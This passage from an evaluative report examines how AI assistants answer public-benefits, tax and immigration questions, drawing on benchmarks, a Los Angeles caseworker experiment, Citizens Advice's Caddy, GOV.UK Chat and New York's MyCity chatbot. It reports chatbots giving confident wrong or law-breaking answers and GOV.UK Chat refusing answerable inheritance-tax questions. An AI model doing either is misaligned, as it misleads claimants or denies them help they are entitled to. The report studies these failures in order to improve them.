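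The Missouri answer met only three of the five criteria in its rubric. Vals AI doesn't show which two it missed, but the client's instructions list the points expected. They include a warning that large balances attract theft, which the model never gave, and that Missouri counts from the date of issue. The model had correctly told her to plan for that rule, but it probably lost a mark because it couldn't confirm it. A confident wrong guess would have lost no more marks, so tuning an assistant to this score would reward guessing.

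The answer was also far too long. It ran to well over a thousand words, with tables, legal citations and several warnings, and someone who reads English poorly might not find the part she needed. An assistant could say most of it in a few lines:

> The money stays on your card after your case closes. I couldn't confirm which expiry rule Missouri uses, but spending each deposit within nine months of getting it is safe under both. You can ask the Family Support Division whether your benefits expire 274 days after it issued them or 274 days after you last used the card.

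The transcript also suggests that part of the 24.5-point gain from conversation may come from a client who knows what to press for. The model never asked the client anything, and her first follow-up was to ask whether it knew for sure which rule Missouri used. GPT-5.5, which played the client, had the expected points in its instructions. This is only one transcript, but a real claimant would seldom know that there were two rules.

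### Questions about UK public services

Majithia and colleagues covered a much wider range of subjects with CitizenQuery-UK (February 2026), a set of 22,066 questions and reference answers. A language model wrote them from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, imitating the style of posts on forums such as Reddit. Each question has an invented asker with a specified age, education, income and region. Eleven models answered from memory. Most were tested on 7,355 questions, but the four OpenAI models accessed through the company's paid service were tested on 500.

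A small model then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer. The score combines two fractions:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference has 10 facts and an answer makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is about 0.82.

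Without example answers in the prompt, the models' median scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, but their means were lower, at 0.75 to 0.87, because a minority of very bad answers pulled them down. OpenAI's o3 had the highest median, 0.96, but a mean of only 0.81. Its published quartile range implies that three-quarters of its answers scored at least 0.85, so the other quarter must have averaged below 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median (0.92) but a higher mean (0.87), and its worst quarter averaged at least 0.57. Haiku would be the safer choice for people who can't easily spot or recover from a bad answer.

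Some of the low scores may be due to flaws in the test itself. In one published example, an employer under 18 can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund. The reference answer is that the money usually takes three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" if she gives her bank details. Three people checked a sample of 100 of the 22,066 question-and-answer pairs, so many similar flaws could remain.

Some of the high scores also look too generous. Haiku's answers averaged about 17 more claims than the references. If a reference has 10 facts and an answer makes 27 claims, only 10 of which match, the score is 0.54. For Haiku to average 0.87, the checker must have accepted many of the extra claims, perhaps because they repeated the same facts in other words, so the score is a poor measure of whether the extra material was true.

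The test can't show when a model should refer someone. The models almost never abstained, and because the detector wrongly flags about one valid answer in 150, most of their abstention rates are indistinguishable from zero. Since an answer that also suggests seeing an expert doesn't count as an abstention, good referrals don't appear in the results. After early trials, Majithia and colleagues also changed their instructions to stop the reference answers from deferring unnecessarily to other authorities. They told the question-writing model to ask only about definite information, too, which excludes many of the questions for which a referral would be right. (GOV.UK Chat, which retrieves official pages before answering, has accuracy figures of its own, which a later section covers.)

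Reference answers and models also go out of date. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the replies to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A benefits assistant could make this last mistake by quoting an accurate English page to someone in Scotland. Asking where the person lives is an easy way to prevent it.

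### Tax

Tax is easier to test because a return has a right answer, down to the dollar. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple US federal returns, and even the best model got fewer than a third right. The models used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

Models have improved a great deal since. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* tests models on 18 tax and benefit amounts across 100 US households, comparing their answers with the output of PolicyEngine's own software. On 30 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol ranked first among 46 models, with 95.0% of amounts exactly right. If the test covers all 18 amounts for every household, that is still nearly one wrong amount per household on average.

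GPT-6 Sol leads *PolicyBench* but came 40th of 50 on *Public Benefits Bench*. Claude Opus 5, which came first on *Public Benefits Bench*, was 20th on *PolicyBench* with 84.0%, or 90.0% when PolicyEngine let it reason before answering. Working out an amount and guiding someone through a program are evidently different skills, so a good score for one is weak evidence about the other. An operator could leave the arithmetic to a calculator like PolicyEngine's and use the model to collect the facts and explain the result.

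*TaxLab*, a test from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, requires the model to collect some of the facts itself. The test has 55 invented taxpayers and 3,142 rules, and a certified accountant checked each rule against its official source. The model gets a blank return, a set of official guidance and only some of the taxpayer's facts. It has to ask a simulated taxpayer for the rest, and she answers only the specific question she is asked. This tests the model's ability to ask questions more fairly than a client who steers the conversation would.

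Of nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every checked field of a tax return right, doing so in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on individual fields, at 91.9%. The 64.0% figure is the relevant one for a taxpayer deciding whether to sign. The final amount was right more often, in up to 81.8% of cases, because some errors don't change it.

Other tests provide less complete evidence. The best score on Vals AI's *TaxEval*, a set of written tax questions, was 80.38% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI then archived the test because scores had "saturated", although the models had apparently not mastered it. *TaxPraBen* (2026) tested 19 models on Chinese tax practice and found that Chinese models did better on local terms and policies, so a model's rank on American tax questions may not hold for another country's.

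### Immigration

There is much less evidence on immigration. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tested two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 52 invented profiles of people whom employers wanted to recruit from abroad. The models had to recommend a residence permit, list the required documents and cite the law. Both gave better guidance when they retrieved legal texts before answering, and the type of permit improved most. This is encouraging because an application for the wrong permit can fail even when the applicant has collected all the right documents. But the results may not apply to asylum seekers, whose position is very different from that of a skilled worker with an employer's support.

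*ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026) compiled 17,058 questions and answers from US policy manuals, regulations, case decisions and community forums, then used them to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Training helped most with procedures, such as travel documents and temporary visas. The model remained weak on complex legal reasoning and on statistics that change over time. Another model marked a sample of 101 answers.

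Neither study tested a leading model, so there is no immigration result comparable to the 95.0% on tax amounts. *Public Benefits Bench* has only six questions on citizenship and immigration status, on which models averaged 51.7%, and Vals AI admits that it covers the subject poorly. Yet an immigration error can cause someone to lose the right to stay. Until somebody runs a larger test, an assistant should probably keep to published procedures, such as which form to use and where to send it, and refer questions about a person's own status to a licensed immigration adviser.

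### Choosing which subjects to refer

Vals AI reports a spread of more than 40 points between topics, so a designer might hope to use topic scores to decide which subjects an assistant should leave to humans. The figures below are averages for each version of the test, taken across the models in the original study with both conversation and web search.

| Topic | Questions | Earlier version | Current version |
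|---|---|---|---|
| Certification periods (how long an approval lasts) | 2 | 66.7% | 86.1% |
| Overpayment | 4 | 66.3% | 74.2% |
| Student eligibility | 10 | 69.9% | 66.2% |
| Payment cards | 20 | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Work requirements | 33 | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Household composition | 22 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| Income | 43 | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Citizenship and immigration status | 6 | 52.6% | 51.7% |
| Fraud | 6 | 45.2% | 41.5% |
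| Denial | 3 | 38.9% | 41.2% |

Most of the spread in scores comes from topics with only a few questions. Only four topics have 20 or more, and their current scores all fall between 54.8% and 60.3%. The score for certification periods, which is based on two questions, rose by 19 points between versions. Denial and fraud scored lowest in both versions, but three different questions about denials might have put that topic in the middle. An operator that marks whole answers as safe or unsafe needs roughly 100 answers per topic to estimate the share of safe ones to within ten percentage points.

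Category labels can also mislead. Overpayment is the second-highest-scoring topic in Vals AI's current ranking, at 74.2%, but when Vals AI sorts the questions by stage of a claim, "overpayments/fraud" scores lowest, at 41.5%. The six questions in that stage appear to be the six on fraud, while the overpayment questions are listed under change reporting. A designer who used only one of the charts would have the assistant either refer everyone who had received a repayment demand to a caseworker or answer all of them, depending on the chart.

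The change-reporting stage is more informative because it has 70 questions. Models averaged 56.0% on it, and one of Vals AI's example questions is whether someone whose hours have been cut has to report the cut. That is reason enough for an assistant to be careful with the woman's question, but not to refer everyone who asks about a change, since some people need only a published rule.

The reasons for the errors are more useful than the rankings. Vals AI's experts found that models struggled when the answer depended on a local office's practice, such as how to rebook a missed interview. An assistant can't look up an unpublished procedure, so it should refer the person to that office, or the agency should publish the procedure. Models also did badly on recent changes to immigrants' eligibility, where an assistant could give the rule it found, with its date, and say what it could not confirm.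 They were also less accurate when several rules interacted, as with the income of a self-employed person in a large household. In such cases, the assistant can ask for the facts one at a time and pass them to a calculator.

*TaxLab* traces errors more precisely, because DAPLab linked every checked field to the rules that produce it. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. With a finding this specific, an operator could let the assistant handle ordinary wages and refer people with large medical bills to a tax professional, after checking that the professional makes fewer errors.

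These topic scores don't account for how much harm an error does. Vals AI plans to classify its questions by stakes, since failing to give someone a local office's opening hours is much less serious than misleading them about whether they qualify. Operators can already account for harm by having the caseworkers who write a rubric mark the points whose omission could make someone lose money, miss a deadline or lose the right to stay. An answer would then count as safe only if it gets all of those points right. A subject where the assistant often misses these points is a candidate for referral, even if its average score there is high.

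## An experiment with caseworkers who receive AI suggestions

Whereas Vals AI tested only models, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave SNAP questions to 125 caseworkers from charities in Los Angeles and measured how a chatbot's suggestions changed their answers. An assistant that advises the caseworker instead of the claimant is attractive because a trained human can catch its mistakes before they reach anybody, and the experiment shows how often that happens.

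### How the experiment worked

The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and other programs, but don't decide cases. They had four years' experience on average. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about invented clients. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, and the right answer depends on her age and whether she is disabled. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or any other outside help.

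GPT-4 drafted the questions from federal records of mistakes that state agencies make in SNAP cases. Professional SNAP case auditors then revised the questions, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer.

Thirty-one caseworkers worked without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had collected answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini beforehand. With the auditors, they picked the most helpful right answer to each question and, for some questions, the most plausible wrong one. They set how many wrong suggestions each caseworker would see, from none to 21. Because they controlled the accuracy, the results don't go out of date when a better model appears.

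The last column of the table shows the average accuracy of the suggestions each group saw, which is also what its members would have scored by following every suggestion.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score | Score if they had followed every suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49.0% | – |
| 53–73% right | 26 | 57.1% | 63% |
| 80–93% right | 17 | 73.2% | 87% |
| 96–100% right | 51 | 76.3% | 98% |

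Even poor suggestions helped on average. But in every group the caseworkers did worse than the chatbot would have done alone, and the gap grew from 6 points to 22 as the suggestions improved. The caseworkers were no faster with suggestions, taking a little over half a minute per question either way.

### Following wrong suggestions and ignoring right ones

To separate the effects of correct and incorrect suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which they had an incorrect suggestion to show. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly without a suggestion. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 18.

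Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Unaided caseworkers got 75% of these right, and a wrong suggestion cut that by about two-thirds. Through over-reliance on the chatbot, many caseworkers presumably got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it.

On hard questions, the larger problem was that caseworkers relied too little on correct suggestions. Without suggestions, they got 22% right, about what they would have scored by guessing among four or five options. When every suggestion was right, they reached 65%, which means they still got about a third of the hard questions wrong with the correct answer on the screen.

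Both faults would follow if caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. If we assume that caseworkers either adopt a suggestion or answer as they would have alone, the averages for the 35 questions imply that they adopted a little over half of the right suggestions and about half of the wrong ones. Other results are consistent with this explanation. The accuracy that caseworkers attributed to their chatbot had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they did not follow a good chatbot significantly more often than a bad one. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

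The figures for easy and hard questions should be treated with some caution, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the unaided group had done on them. That group gave only about 16 answers per question on average, so some questions counted as easy partly because the group was lucky. This would exaggerate the harm of wrong suggestions on easy questions and the benefit of right ones on hard questions. Since the researchers chose the most plausible wrong answers they could find, a real chatbot's errors might also be easier to spot.

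### Why 49% is not the accuracy of a referral

The experiment didn't measure q, the chance that a referral ends in correct help. Using 0.49 as q anyway would make most referrals look like a bad choice.

A caseworker who doesn't know a rule can normally look it up in a manual, ask a colleague or ring the agency. In the researchers' survey, 63% of the caseworkers said they used Google at least once a day. In the experiment, they could use none of these sources, and they had to answer questions about matters that trained officials are known to get wrong. They said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work.

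But the multiple-choice format probably raises the score, since a person who doesn't know the answer can guess, and real clients don't supply a list of options. When the researchers gave a working chatbot 89 of the questions, it got 85% right as multiple choice and 76% as open questions.

Attention is another problem. Halfway through, an attention check told caseworkers to pick a particular wrong answer, and only 63% did. Gosciak and colleagues kept everyone in the main results, arguing that distraction is part of the job, and found no significant difference in accuracy between those who passed the check and those who failed. That choice is reasonable, but a caseworker is likely to concentrate harder on a client who may lose her food money than on the 24th question of a survey.

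Accuracy fell steeply as questions got harder, which does bear on q. An assistant with a sensible threshold refers the questions it is more likely to get wrong. If caseworkers also find those questions hard, q for the referrals is lower than the caseworkers' average accuracy. Questions whose right answer depends on the client's circumstances may be among these, since caseworkers scored lower on them with or without suggestions. An operator should therefore measure q on the kinds of question its assistant refers, with caseworkers using their usual tools.

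### The chatbot in daily use

The working chatbot belongs to Nava, an American company that builds software for public services. Nava staff also co-wrote the paper on the experiment. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County.

According to Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, this chatbot answers only from official documents that staff have chosen, and it is instructed to say it doesn't know when those documents lack the answer. Below each answer it shows source passages, which ordinary software copies so that the language model can't invent them. The suggestions in the experiment had no such passages. Caseworkers may catch more errors when they can read the rule, but the failed attention checks suggest that many wouldn't take the time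 to read it. The instruction to abstain covers only missing answers, so it doesn't help when the model misreads a rule that is in the documents.

About 65% of the caseworkers used the chatbot, sending 14 prompts each on average, or roughly one a week. Use fell as the pilot went on, and was higher at sites that take in clients quickly than at those that work with the same families for a long time. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some of the reasons. Caseworkers who checked benefits only once or twice a month forgot the tool was there. Some worried that its rules were out of date and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. Others felt they already knew the answer.

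That last reason affects how far the experiment applies. In the experiment, suggestions appeared whether or not the caseworker wanted them, while in the pilot she had to ask for them. Having to ask protects her from wrong suggestions about things she knows, which did the most damage in the experiment, but it also means that a caseworker who is confidently mistaken never sees the correction.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. This relative increase seems to come from the experiment, where caseworkers' scores rose from 49% to 70% when they received suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set. It does not measure the accuracy of what clients in the pilot were told. The pilot's results on whether the tool made the work less taxing were inconclusive because there were too few caseworkers and too few replies to the final survey.

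Staff approval is also an unreliable guide to whether such a tool helps. The Colorado study by Magesh and colleagues was also a randomised trial, in which eight unemployment adjudicators drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers with and without AI suggestions. All eight rated the tool useful. But reviewers who didn't know which drafts were written with it showed no clear preference for those drafts, and the tool saved an average of four seconds per case, which could easily be due to chance. The exceptions were two adjudicators who said the tool often raised topics they would have missed. Reviewers had rated these two adjudicators' unaided drafts below their colleagues', but that gap disappeared with the tool. Two people are very little evidence, but an agency with many new staff might reasonably expect more from such a tool than one with experienced staff.

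### A supervisor between the chatbot and the adviser

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, has supervisors check the AI's answers before its front-line advisers use them. Its branches in Greater Manchester built a tool called Caddy, which they have since developed with the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the procedure used in the pilot. An adviser types in a client's question, and Caddy drafts a reply from GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance. A supervisor then edits the draft and approves or rejects it. The adviser gives the client the approved answer in her own words, so the client never deals with the software.

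UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports results from more than 1,000 calls. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without changes, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. Both results are self-reported, and given the results of the Los Angeles experiment, an adviser's confidence in AI-assisted advice is weak evidence that the advice is right.

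Caddy's 80% approval rate can differ from its accuracy, although Stanford Justice Innovation takes it to mean that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. Suppose 85 of 100 drafts are right, and supervisors approve 76 of those and 4 of the 15 wrong ones. The approval rate is 80%, but one in 20 approved answers is wrong. Supervisors know more than the caseworkers in Los Angeles did and can open the sources, so they probably catch more errors. However, they read a fluent draft before working out their own answer, and most of the drafts they see are fine, which may make errors easier to miss. Citizens Advice could measure how many errors get through by adding drafts with known mistakes to the queue and removing them before they reach an adviser.

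Caddy did worse on vague or incomplete questions, and its developers planned to have it ask follow-up questions. Supervisors were also a bottleneck, and some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. The team was considering allowing this for experienced staff. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), a Q&A from Scotland's membership body for charities, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the supervisor a crucial safeguard but said Citizens Advice planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. The government's page *Building better frontline services* now describes Caddy as sending answers for human checks "when needed". More than 40 local offices use Caddy, and over 70 more are waiting for it.

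Supervisors who are short of time can sensibly check only some drafts, but the Los Angeles results suggest they should choose carefully. Experience barely predicted who did well, so it is a poor reason to let caseworkers approve their own answers. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, so a question shouldn't go unchecked just because it looks routine. A better reason to skip the check is that a supervisor has already verified the same answer against the current rules. Caddy's team has planned a bank of such answers, which would work as long as somebody withdraws an answer when its rule changes. Immigration questions need separate treatment. Pearson explained that Caddy fits the UK's accreditation scheme for immigration advisers because an accredited supervisor validates every response, and an unchecked answer would lose that protection.

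### Whether to withhold doubtful suggestions

Every caseworker in the treatment group saw a suggestion for every question, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the chatbot keeps a doubtful one to itself. Its results do allow a rough estimate. Let s be the chance that a suggestion is right, G the gain in the caseworker's accuracy from seeing a right one, and H the loss from seeing a wrong one. If she would otherwise answer as well as she does alone, showing the suggestion helps when sG is greater than (1 − s)H, which means when

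s > H/(G + H)

| Questions | Gain from a right suggestion (G) | Loss from a wrong one (H) | Show the suggestion if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 10 points | about 50 points | 83% |
| Hard (20) | 45 points | 9 points | 17% |
| All 35, including 11 of medium difficulty | 35 points | 18 points | 34% |

On hard questions, then, even a suggestion that is probably wrong is worth showing, because the caseworker's accuracy is already low and can't fall much further. On easy questions, the chatbot should show a suggestion only when its confidence is fairly high. Learning to defer relies on the same reasoning, but here the caseworker sees the suggestion before deciding.

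A threshold that suits the public could therefore be much too strict for caseworkers. In the earlier invented example of selective prediction, a confidence threshold of 0.60 withheld 200 answers, 57% of which were right. Hiding those answers from a caseworker would make her less accurate if the questions were hard and more accurate if they were easy.

The chatbot has no information about what the caseworker knows. An operator could measure caseworkers' unaided accuracy by topic and set a separate threshold for each topic. It could also ask the caseworker to enter her own answer first, and show a doubtful suggestion only if she says she is unsure. That might protect what she already knows, but it would take longer and wouldn't help caseworkers who are sure of a wrong answer.

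The formula also assumes that a caseworker who sees no suggestion behaves as if the chatbot didn't exist. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) pointed out that earlier work had not modelled how telling people about a deferral affects their accuracy. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians. Each clinician read case notes for patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

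Clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong. Seeing the AI's wrong predictions lowered this to 50%. A second group, who instead saw a message that the model "defers to you", recovered part of the lost accuracy. But they left patients who needed treatment untreated significantly more often than clinicians did without AI, particularly if they had not used AI in their practice before. This happened even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the model might or might not have predicted the condition. The experiment also favored withholding predictions, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to remove every wrong one, which no real confidence score could do.

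It isn't clear why the clinicians missed more treatments. They may have assumed that a condition was absent when the model's output didn't mention it. A caseworker could make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant lists the deductions that a client can claim but withholds a doubtful suggestion about medical travel. If the caseworker takes the omission to mean that the client can't claim medical travel, the client loses money, and neither of them has any reason to check again.

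This is a good argument against leaving a blank. An assistant that doubts its suggestion could write, "I couldn't confirm whether she can deduct medical travel. It depends on her age and whether she is disabled," and quote the relevant passage of the manual underneath. The caseworker could then check the passage without being given a conclusion to copy. Gosciak and colleagues recommend verbatim citations for a similar reason, and suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. They are more doubtful about general warnings, which can reduce trust in correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. When 96% to 100% of suggestions are already right, distrust of correct suggestions is the larger problem, and general warnings would add to it.

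We don't yet know whether a partial suggestion works better than a full one or none, but new tools offer a chance to settle this. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* describes a pilot of a Claude-based tool that answers caseworkers' questions about SNAP policy. A pilot like this could randomly vary what caseworkers see when the model is unsure, while letting them consult their manuals and colleagues as usual. It should count missed entitlements separately from mistaken approvals, because average accuracy alone would have hidden the harm in the clinicians' case.

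## What deployed assistants do when they cannot answer

When members of the public use an assistant directly, no caseworker can catch a wrong answer before they act on it, so the operator has to decide in advance what the assistant should do when it has no good answer. The UK's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, has described its choices in unusual detail. Its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, uses official guidance to answer questions in the GOV.UK phone app. It became available to all the app's users in March 2026, and in the first seven weeks more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

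### A question's path through GOV.UK Chat

Ordinary software first scans each message for anything that looks like a phone number, an email address or a bank card number. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user so, according to the tool's official record, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. This protects the user's privacy. But if someone asks whether they have to fill in a tax return and pastes in a letter from the tax office with its helpline number at the top, the system will presumably reject that easy question too.

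A language model then sorts the message by intent. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that this "question router" distinguishes greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK content can answer, and chooses a type of response from a fixed set. Chat does not give advice, so the response the man gets depends heavily on how the router classifies his message. "Do I need to register?" and "Should I register?" may mean the same thing to him, but the second sounds more like a request for advice.

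If his question passes, the system searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into some 700,000 sections, for the passages closest to it in meaning. It gives extra weight to current and authoritative pages. As Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out, the guidance leaves out the manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority, so the system cannot cover some finer points of tax.

The model then writes an answer from those passages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, Chat gives a partial answer and directs the man to the nearest relevant page. If his question is ambiguous, it asks him to clarify. The team added clarifying questions after its first pilot, in which some people received no answer because of how they phrased their questions. Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to reply, so a clarifying question adds little delay beyond the time he takes to type his response.

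Another model checks the draft's tone and quality and looks for anything that amounts to advice. The user sees the draft only if it passes.

The "human review" entry in the DSIT record describes review by users, who can see which pages an answer came from and are encouraged by the app to check them. Staff monitor the system and review samples of conversations, but users are the only people who check a particular answer before relying on it, even though they didn't know the answer when they asked.

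### What 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate leave out

GOV.UK Chat had two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked an app version 2,670 questions over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that Chat now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

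These figures don't show whether Chat abstained on the questions it would have got wrong, although they resemble selective risk and coverage. Out of 1,000 in-scope questions, it would answer 880, about 792 of them accurately, and leave 120 unanswered. The published figures would be the same whether it would have got those 120 right or wrong. If it would have got them all wrong, abstaining cut the error rate from about 21% to 10%. If it would have got 108 of them right, the same 90% as for the rest, abstaining prevented 12 errors but denied 108 people a correct answer, and the error rate among its answers was no lower than if it had answered everything.

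Staff could tell these cases apart by grading the answers Chat withheld. According to the DSIT record, the system keeps the details of individual model responses for 12 months, so the team may already have the drafts that failed the final check. For questions the router stopped earlier, the team could run a sample through a test copy with the router switched off.

Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and the Government Digital Service explains that many "inaccurate" answers deal with only some parts of a question. This strict standard suits full answers, but it could count against a partial answer that openly names what it leaves out, which is often what Chat should give. The 10% may therefore include both harmless gaps and errors that could cost somebody thousands of pounds.

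The answer rate also depends on which questions the team counts as in scope. If the team classes "Should I register?" as a request for advice, and therefore out of scope, refusing it doesn't lower the rate. A stricter router could even raise the rate.

Sampling error is a smaller worry. The team reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, and if both figures come from that review, each has a sampling error of less than two percentage points. The finding that 73% of app users thought Chat useful is much less certain, because it seems to be based on 45 survey responses.

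Other operators publish even less informative numbers. In response to a parliamentary question about how effective the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency's webchat was, a UK transport minister reported that its chatbot had answered 498,780 customers in 2025–26 without human involvement (Parallel Parliament, *Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency*, 2026). That figure may well include drivers who got a useless reply and closed the window. To know whether the chatbot helped, the agency would have to count how many of those customers rang about the same thing within the next few days.

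### Wrong answers and needless refusals

Outside testers have found Chat answering when it should have held back, and holding back when it could have answered.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on tax problems affecting people with little money, tested GOV.UK's chatbot, Chat, in May 2026 and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Some answers were good. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filling in a tax return, Chat gave the right threshold of £10,000 and warned that other factors might still require a return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said that no capital gains tax would arise. In fact, the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax despite receiving no money.

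The group also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps with heating bills. Chat replied that they did not. The answer depends on total taxable income, and anyone with more than £35,000 may have to repay. This person would be over the limit if they also earned £3,000 from a part-time job. Later in its reply, Chat suggested checking whether income was above the threshold and linked to the right page, but the group worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

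This is the same failure as in the Colorado unemployment cases, where models decided before they had the facts. A better reply would have been "Do you have any other income?" Chat can ask clarifying questions, but the team introduced them for ambiguous questions. This one is unambiguous and looks complete, which is presumably why Chat didn't ask for more information.

When a writer for Which?, the UK consumer organisation, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, it refused twice. On the third attempt it said its response hadn't met its content guidelines, perhaps because it was unclear or misleading, or amounted to professional advice, and told her to rephrase. She did, and it refused again. GOV.UK has public pages on the gifts and exemptions that affect inheritance tax, so Chat could have summarised those and left the planning to an adviser.

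These results suggest that Chat's refusals depend more on whether a question sounds like a request for advice than on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Chat gave a confident but wrong answer to the question about the sister's house, which is a request for a fact, and did not answer the inheritance tax question, which is a request for instructions. A filter for advice may be sensible for other reasons, including who is legally responsible for the answer, but an operator also needs an estimate of p, the chance that the answer is right.

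"Rephrase your question" is also bad guidance when the wording isn't the problem. It makes the person try several more times and gives her no reason to think anybody else could help.

Omissions were harder to spot. When Which? asked about tax on rental income, Chat gave the £1,000 allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It didn't mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their expenses, or that new digital record-keeping rules apply to those with more than £50,000 of income. Chat explained the digital rules in detail when asked about them directly, but a landlord who hadn't heard of them wouldn't know to ask.

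None of these tests gives a reliable error rate. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found accuracy below 90% but stresses that its sample was small and covered only tax. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) relays further examples that the tax expert Dan Neidle gave to *The Times*, including wrong thresholds for tax-free childcare. Experts looking for mistakes will tend to choose questions that produce them, but the examples still show which kinds of error get past the final check.

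### MyCity: a warning on top of illegal advice

New York City's MyCity chatbot made worse mistakes. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, Colin Lecher of the news outlet The Markup reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* that it had told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with rental assistance, employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three, with few exceptions.

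The chatbot's page already carried a warning that it might produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. Mayor Eric Adams accepted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online while the city worked on it. The city also strengthened the warning that the answers were not legal advice. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, described the chatbot as unusable and said he would shut it down to save money.

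A warning can help only people who read it. If a landlord relies on the chatbot and wrongly turns a family away, the harm falls on the family, who never saw the warning. The same is true of a waiter whose employer keeps part of his tips on the chatbot's advice. A general warning doesn't help a conscientious landlord much either, because it applies equally to the chatbot's correct answers. He would have to check every answer himself, which would leave him little reason to use the chatbot.

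The city could have had lawyers write fixed answers to questions like these, because the rules on rental assistance, tips and cash are settled and depend little on who is asking. Fixed answers would have been safer than generated answers or referrals, and landlords wouldn't have had to wait on the phone to learn that they can't refuse a voucher.

### Human backup in Britain and New York

Some people in the GOV.UK pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, but GOV.UK Chat didn't offer this in March 2026. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) had reported that the team was exploring how to hand users over to departments' customer support. The team apparently still hadn't added a handover by August 2026. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026), published that month, describes quick answers drawn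 only from guidance, and *Download the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2025), last updated a day later, lists nothing more.

The comments under the December 2025 post show how much people want help from a human. Readers asked about a lost phone number, a visa application they wanted to cancel and a login that kept failing. Staff usually replied by asking which service they meant or linking to a contact page. These readers had questions about their own cases and used the comment box to ask them. Many of Chat's users are probably in the same position.

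The government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), says that helplines will stay open and suggests that Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. If it does, officials will have more time for the other callers, and referrals should succeed more often. But people whom Chat turns away will ring the same helplines, so needless refusals will use up some of that time.

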